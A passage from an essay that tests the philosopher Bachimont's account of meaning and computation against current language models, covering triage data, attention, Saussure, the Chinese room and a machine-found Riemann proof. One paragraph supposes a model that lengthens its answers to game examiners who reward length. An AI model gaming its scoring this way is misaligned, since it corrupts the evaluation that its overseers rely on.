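People add a further complication because they interpret the systems they belong to. Bachimont calls this "hermeneutic complexity" and says it can falsify any model of their behaviour. If patients learn that the chest-pain program sends those with arm pain to the front of the queue, some will start to mention arm pain, and a rule that may have been accurate will stop being so.

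### Finding the way back to the data

Computed results are also hard to understand because the data have lost their connection to their origin. Bachimont called this an "amnesia of origin" in 2016 and contrasted data with measurements. Physicists who read an instrument have a theory that covers both how it works and what it measures. Data scientists put information from many sources into a common format and deliberately ignore how people obtained it. Bachimont regards this as a strength because it lets them combine things that no single theory covers. But although a table still shows the items someone put in it, the result of a calculation such as an average does not.

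Suppose a program finds that chest-pain patients with diabetes die less often than those without it. An analyst might conclude that diabetes protects the heart, but a nurse might know that the hospital sends diabetic patients straight to intensive care. The records contain the deaths and diagnoses, but the pattern comes from how the hospital treated the patients.

Bachimont thinks analysts in this position face the paradox in Plato's *Meno* that we cannot recognise something new unless we already know it. Since the data no longer come with their own explanation, he argues, analysts can interpret a result only through what they already know, so data science can teach them nothing new. This overstates the difficulty. Doctors need prior knowledge to be surprised by the finding about diabetes, but they can still learn from it, because it conflicts with what they expect and so gives them a reason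 to ask the nurse.

His practical suggestions do not depend on the paradox. Designers should check that the format a calculation requires suits the way people collected the data. Analysts should state their hypotheses about the data, even if these are only common sense. Since nobody can inspect millions of records individually, software should offer intermediate displays that show how particular groups of data contributed to a result. In the diabetes case, a display that separated patients by ward would probably have revealed the explanation.

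In 2020, Bachimont gave such proposals a wider purpose. He argues that more sophisticated algorithms will not make the results intelligible, because they too are only blind calculations. In his view, societies need "new mediations" between computed results and human interpretation, including a "rhetoric of intelligibility" for explaining the results and a "politics of control" over technical processes rather than people. He does not specify in the article who should have this control or what powers they would need. A doctor can see from a display by ward that the program's results are wrong for the diabetic patients, but someone still has to give the doctor the time to look at it and the authority to overrule the program.

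## Does the argument hold against today's language models?

Bachimont had worked out nearly all of this argument by 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Bachimont has since discussed such systems in two calls for papers for the journal *Intelligibilité du numérique*. In *Le 4ème paradigme en question* (2025), Lise Verlaet and Bachimont state that generative AI learns correlations between expressions, whether those expressions depict the world truthfully, fictionally or wrongly, and that such correlations are not knowledge about the world. *Récits et intelligence artificielle générative* (2025), which Bachimont coordinated with Verlaet and Serge Bouchardon, consists mostly of questions, including how far a string of characters generated by an algorithm can count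 as a story. Neither call applies the 2021 argument in detail to how a language model works, so anyone who applies it to a particular system has to infer what Bachimont would say.

### More data and better algorithms

In 2021, Bachimont argued that improving systems will not close the gap between computation and meaning. He supported this claim by distinguishing three kinds of complexity.

"Analytic complexity" comes from scientific laws. Physicists isolate one aspect of the world, such as motion, and describe it with equations, but even simple equations can produce behaviour that nobody can predict in practice. Bachimont has chaos theory in mind. In a standard example, you take a number x between 0 and 1, replace it with 4x(1 − x), and repeat. Starting from 0.2 gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. A small difference in the starting number roughly doubles at each step on average, so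 two numbers that differ by a millionth usually lead to unrelated results after about twenty steps.

Engineers face "synthetic complexity" when they combine parts that no single theory covers. An airliner's engines, wings and software each have their own theory, but they affect one another through feedback, and engineers have to manage the aircraft without a science of the whole. Language models seem complex in both ways. Each operation in a model is simple arithmetic, but nobody can work out from the arithmetic alone how the model will answer a given question.

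The patients who learn to mention arm pain add "hermeneutic complexity" to the hospital's queue. A thermostat also responds to feedback, but the patients can think about the queue from outside and about what lies beyond it. Bachimont quotes Pascal, who wrote that the universe swallows him up like a point in space, while in thought he comprehends the universe. According to Bachimont, more data and better algorithms can improve a machine's approximation of interpretation, but the approximation still differs in kind from interpretation itself.

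The classification clarifies this claim but gives it little independent support. Suppose a user describes to a language model how examiners will score its answers, and the model then produces longer answers because the examiners reward length. Its output depends on a description of the system it belongs to, and may spoil the scoring as the patients spoiled the triage rule. Bachimont would presumably say that the model has only processed more data, whereas the patients understood their situation. But that reply relies on his earlier argument that only a living being has a "here" and an "elsewhere", so a reader who rejected that argument has no new reason to accept it.

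### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Searle imagines someone who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People pass in questions in Chinese, and the person matches the shapes of the characters against the rules and passes out answers as good as a native speaker's, without understanding any of them. Searle and Bachimont agree that rules about shapes do not produce understanding, and that attaching sensors to a computer only gives it more shapes to process. Searle thinks the computer lacks the causal powers of the brain, which some other physical system might in principle have. Bachimont thinks it lacks the relation between signs and absent things, and a situation that living beings share. He also gives a larger role to the people outside the room, because he thinks their reading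 turns the slips of paper into texts. In Searle's story, they are simply mistaken about who is answering them.

### How a language model represents a word

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It replaces each token with a list of numbers, then uses a procedure called attention to adjust the list based on the surrounding tokens. A French parliamentary report published by the Sénat explains attention under the heading "intégrer le contexte" ("integrating the context").

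The French word *avocat* ("lawyer" or "avocado") shows roughly how this works. Suppose each list has only two numbers, the first high for words common in texts about law and the second high for words common in texts about food. *Tribunal* might have the list (10, 0), *salade* (0, 10) and *avocat* (5, 5). If *avocat* occurs near *salade* and attention gives the two words equal weight, the new list for *avocat* is the average of the two lists, (2.5, 7.5). Near *tribunal*, it would be (7.5, 2.5), so the same six letters have a different representation in each sentence.

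Real models use lists of hundreds or thousands of numbers and repeat the procedure through many layers. The numbers seldom have such tidy labels. The models also compute how much weight each neighbour should get. The model then assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the software chooses one, often with some randomness. During training, another program compares the model's predictions with real texts and slightly changes the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Words that people use in similar ways tend to get similar lists, although nobody has given the model a definition.

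All these steps are blind in Bachimont's sense, because a machine can multiply and add without knowing what the numbers are for. In 2021 he remarked that engineers find it hard to build tools that recognise the meaningful parts of a text, but that remark is now out of date. Today's models can usually find every reference to a lawyer in a chapter, including "she" and "that old crook". The mismatch between characters and meaningful parts remains, but it turned out to be much less of an obstacle.

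### Is this a form of meaning?

Some of the best support for the view that language models capture at least part of meaning comes from the linguistic tradition Bachimont himself uses. Ferdinand de Saussure, who introduced the distinction between signifier and signified, also held that a word has a "value" that depends on how it differs from other words. French *mouton* covers both the animal and its meat, while English has "sheep" and "mutton". So *mouton* and "sheep" differ in value even when both refer to the same animal. Someone could discover the difference between "sheep" and "mutton" from texts alone, since "mutton" often appears near "roast" and "sheep" often appears near "graze". A language model records differences of this kind in great detail.

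The call on stories acknowledges the force of this view. If speaking means committing oneself in the world and addressing others who may respond, it says, a machine probably does not speak. But on what the call describes as a structuralist view, a machine can be a source of utterances, because it selects one possibility from a system of differences, turns the language it has learned into a particular statement, and builds on people's earlier statements. The call suggests that studying AI's output alone probably cannot settle the matter, and recommends studying the commitment of the people who write with AI.

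Knowing how words differ may not be enough to know what they are about. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the theories of Frege and Bertrand Russell to examine how models handle words and sentences, and arrives at a "more nuanced picture" of their potential. Frege distinguished an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, from its sense, the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. A model can distinguish the two phrases by the words around them, but it is less clear what would connect either phrase to the planet.

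But people can also refer to things they have never encountered. Nobody alive has met Julius Caesar, yet we can talk about him because we use a name that others used before us. A defender of language models can ask why the same chain of use should not connect a model's words to Caesar. Bachimont could answer that we understand Caesar's absence because we have known other people who were present and then absent. That seems a plausible account of how we understand the dead, but a model's sentence could still be about Caesar in a thinner sense that requires only the right connection to earlier speakers.

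*On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme* reports Beatrice Fazi's bolder argument that language models produce genuine language by combining material into coherent "worlds" of their own, through a synthesis modelled on Kant's account of the mind. The article draws on phenomenology and the philosopher Donald Davidson to dispute the idea that these worlds are separate from shared human experience. Davidson argued that we can recognise something as a language only if we can interpret much of it as about the world we live in. If he is right, a defender of language models would do better to claim that the models take part in our language than that they have a world of their own. That claim is closer to Bachimont's emphasis on a shared world, but it doesn't require every participant to be alive.

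Other writers explain the models' fluency without attributing understanding to them. Durt, Froese and Fuchs argue that language models capture statistical patterns in human language use, which is intertwined with people's experience and understanding. On this view, a model can describe a caress convincingly because people who have felt one wrote about it. This fits Bachimont's claim that data get their meaning from their history. Sybille Krämer, in *How should the generative power of Large Language Models (LLMs) be interpreted?*, also holds that chatbots give appropriate answers without understanding language or having access to the world. She adds that successful interaction between people and technology depends on their differences. Bachimont similarly values machines for producing what we would not have thought of.

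In *Not Minds, but Signs* (2025), Davide Picca also proposes that we stop treating language models as minds. He thinks their main function is to recombine linguistic forms, place them in new contexts and circulate them. He still describes this as manipulating signs, whereas Bachimont in 2021 would have said that the machine handles only pebbles, which become signs when somebody reads them.

Part of the disagreement is about what "context" means. *Computational hermeneutics* (2026) applies theories of interpretation from the humanities to generative AI and calls the systems "context machines", on the grounds that meaning emerges only in context. A language model does use context in the sense of the surrounding words. Bachimont denies that a machine can have a context in another sense, the situation in which someone reads the words and has to respond. If a tenant pastes an eviction notice into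 a chatbot, the model can use the words of the notice to explain the deadline, but the tenant is the one who may have to move out.

So the claim in *Le 4ème paradigme en question* that models learn nothing about the world seems too strong. For instance, towns that people often mention together tend to be near each other, so a correlation between their names can carry information about geography. The same call accepts that exploring data can reveal unsuspected links between data and what they represent. Bachimont can still say that this is information only for us, but that claim is about who can understand the correlations and leaves open how much of the world they reflect.

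### What the Riemann proof tests

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

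This does not refute Bachimont, who expects unintelligent means to accomplish what we need intelligence to do. In 2020, he compared AI's successes to those of nineteenth-century industrial chemistry, which was as remote from the chemistry of living things as AI is from natural intelligence. Ammonia production, industrialized slightly later, illustrates the comparison. Factories make ammonia from nitrogen at several hundred degrees and under high pressure, while soil bacteria do it at ordinary temperatures. The methods differ greatly, but both produce real ammonia. Similarly, a proof found by a machine is still a proof. Whether the machine understood it is a separate question, because understanding is not part of the proof.

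Checking the proof is blind in the sense Bachimont defined. If one line is "A" and another is "if A, then B", the checker can accept "B" by comparing the expressions and applying a rule. It would accept the same proof if someone replaced "prime" with "lettuce" throughout. But the checker cannot establish that the formal statement expresses what Riemann conjectured, so mathematicians have to read the definitions to confirm it.

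Finding the proof is a harder case for Bachimont. The call on stories points out that a Turing machine can derive every theorem of a formal system but cannot pick out the mathematically interesting ones. But nobody could have found this proof by trying the possibilities in order. Even with only two options at each step, a hundred steps would give about 10<sup>30</sup> paths, so the search must have favoured promising directions. Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". This suggests that the machine did much of the selecting, at least towards the end. Either it is possible to select well without grasping meaning, as Bachimont would have to say, or the machine had some grasp of the mathematics.

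The call offers a distinction that might help Bachimont. "Combinatorial" invention explores a space of possibilities that data and rules have fixed in advance, while "imaginative" invention changes the space. Bachimont could classify the proof as combinatorial, since Lean's rules determined in advance what would count as a proof. But those rules constrain human mathematicians who write in Lean too. A new definition may change which ideas they consider, but formally it only abbreviates something they could already express. If changing which ideas one considers is enough for imagination, a machine could in principle show imagination by introducing a useful definition. Otherwise, much of human mathematics is combinatorial too. The call also raises the question of whether people, too, are confined to a limited environment in which they repeat variations on the same forms.

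### Long tasks and key findings

Citing the engineer Luc Julia, Bachimont also suggested in 2020 that machines use extensive technical resources to perform tasks that are "isolées et sporadiques" ("isolated and sporadic"), such as playing chess or Go and interpreting images. He contrasted them with humans, who solve problems with few resources and as part of a single life whose future is open.

The remark about isolated tasks no longer describes the best systems well. AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools over many steps, often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. An agent may read thousands of lines of code, change some of them, run a test, find that the change broke something else and try another approach. Its later steps depend on what happened earlier. Bachimont could reply that an agent's work still lacks the unity of a life,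 since it usually begins with someone's request and ends when that request is met. But his argument would then depend on life again, and no longer on the kind of tasks machines can do.

Bachimont's point about economy holds up better today. Developers train language models on trillions of words, far more than any child hears before learning to talk. But economy is a matter of degree, and engineers may find ways to train models on less, so it cannot support the claim that people and models differ in kind.

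Some weaknesses of current models resemble those we would expect from Bachimont's account. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. Verlaet and Bachimont had written that a machine cannot judge the value or relevance of the material it receives, and picking out key findings requires such a judgement.

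However, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% when graded by hand against that standard, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two of Anthropic's models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. These results look like differences of degree, and new employees also have trouble deciding which findings matter. In any case, Bachimont cannot easily use the models' failures as evidence. He allows that blind computation can simulate interpretation more and more closely, so even a perfect score would not count against his claim about meaning, and failures therefore do not support it. The tests can measure how much blind computation can do, a question he leaves open.

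### Who supplies the concepts?

Researchers can also look inside a model to learn more than its answers reveal. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued that individual neurons, the numerical units of a network, are mostly understandable. He estimated that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if one treats positive and negative activations separately. The standard view had been that neurons mix unrelated concepts. Chalmers had also assumed, in his 1992 argument, that single nodes don't represent anything.

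Bachimont could reply that the researchers supply the concepts. Suppose they notice that a neuron becomes active for passages about courts, contracts and barristers, and label it "law". The network contains only a number that rises and falls, and the label comes from the researchers. The label might also be wrong, since the neuron might respond to formal language and be just as active for a wedding invitation.

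This reply is right about the label but doesn't explain the neuron's pattern of responses. The neuron responded to those passages before anyone examined it, and researchers can test their label with new passages or change the neuron's activity and see whether the model's answers about law change. If the label passes these tests, the network makes the distinction whether or not anyone interprets it. That is close to the "computational content" that Bachimont attributed to programs in 1993 and later dropped, and it is a reason for him to restore the idea. He could do so and still deny that the network knows what a court is, since a neuron may reliably distinguish legal passages without anything mattering to the network.
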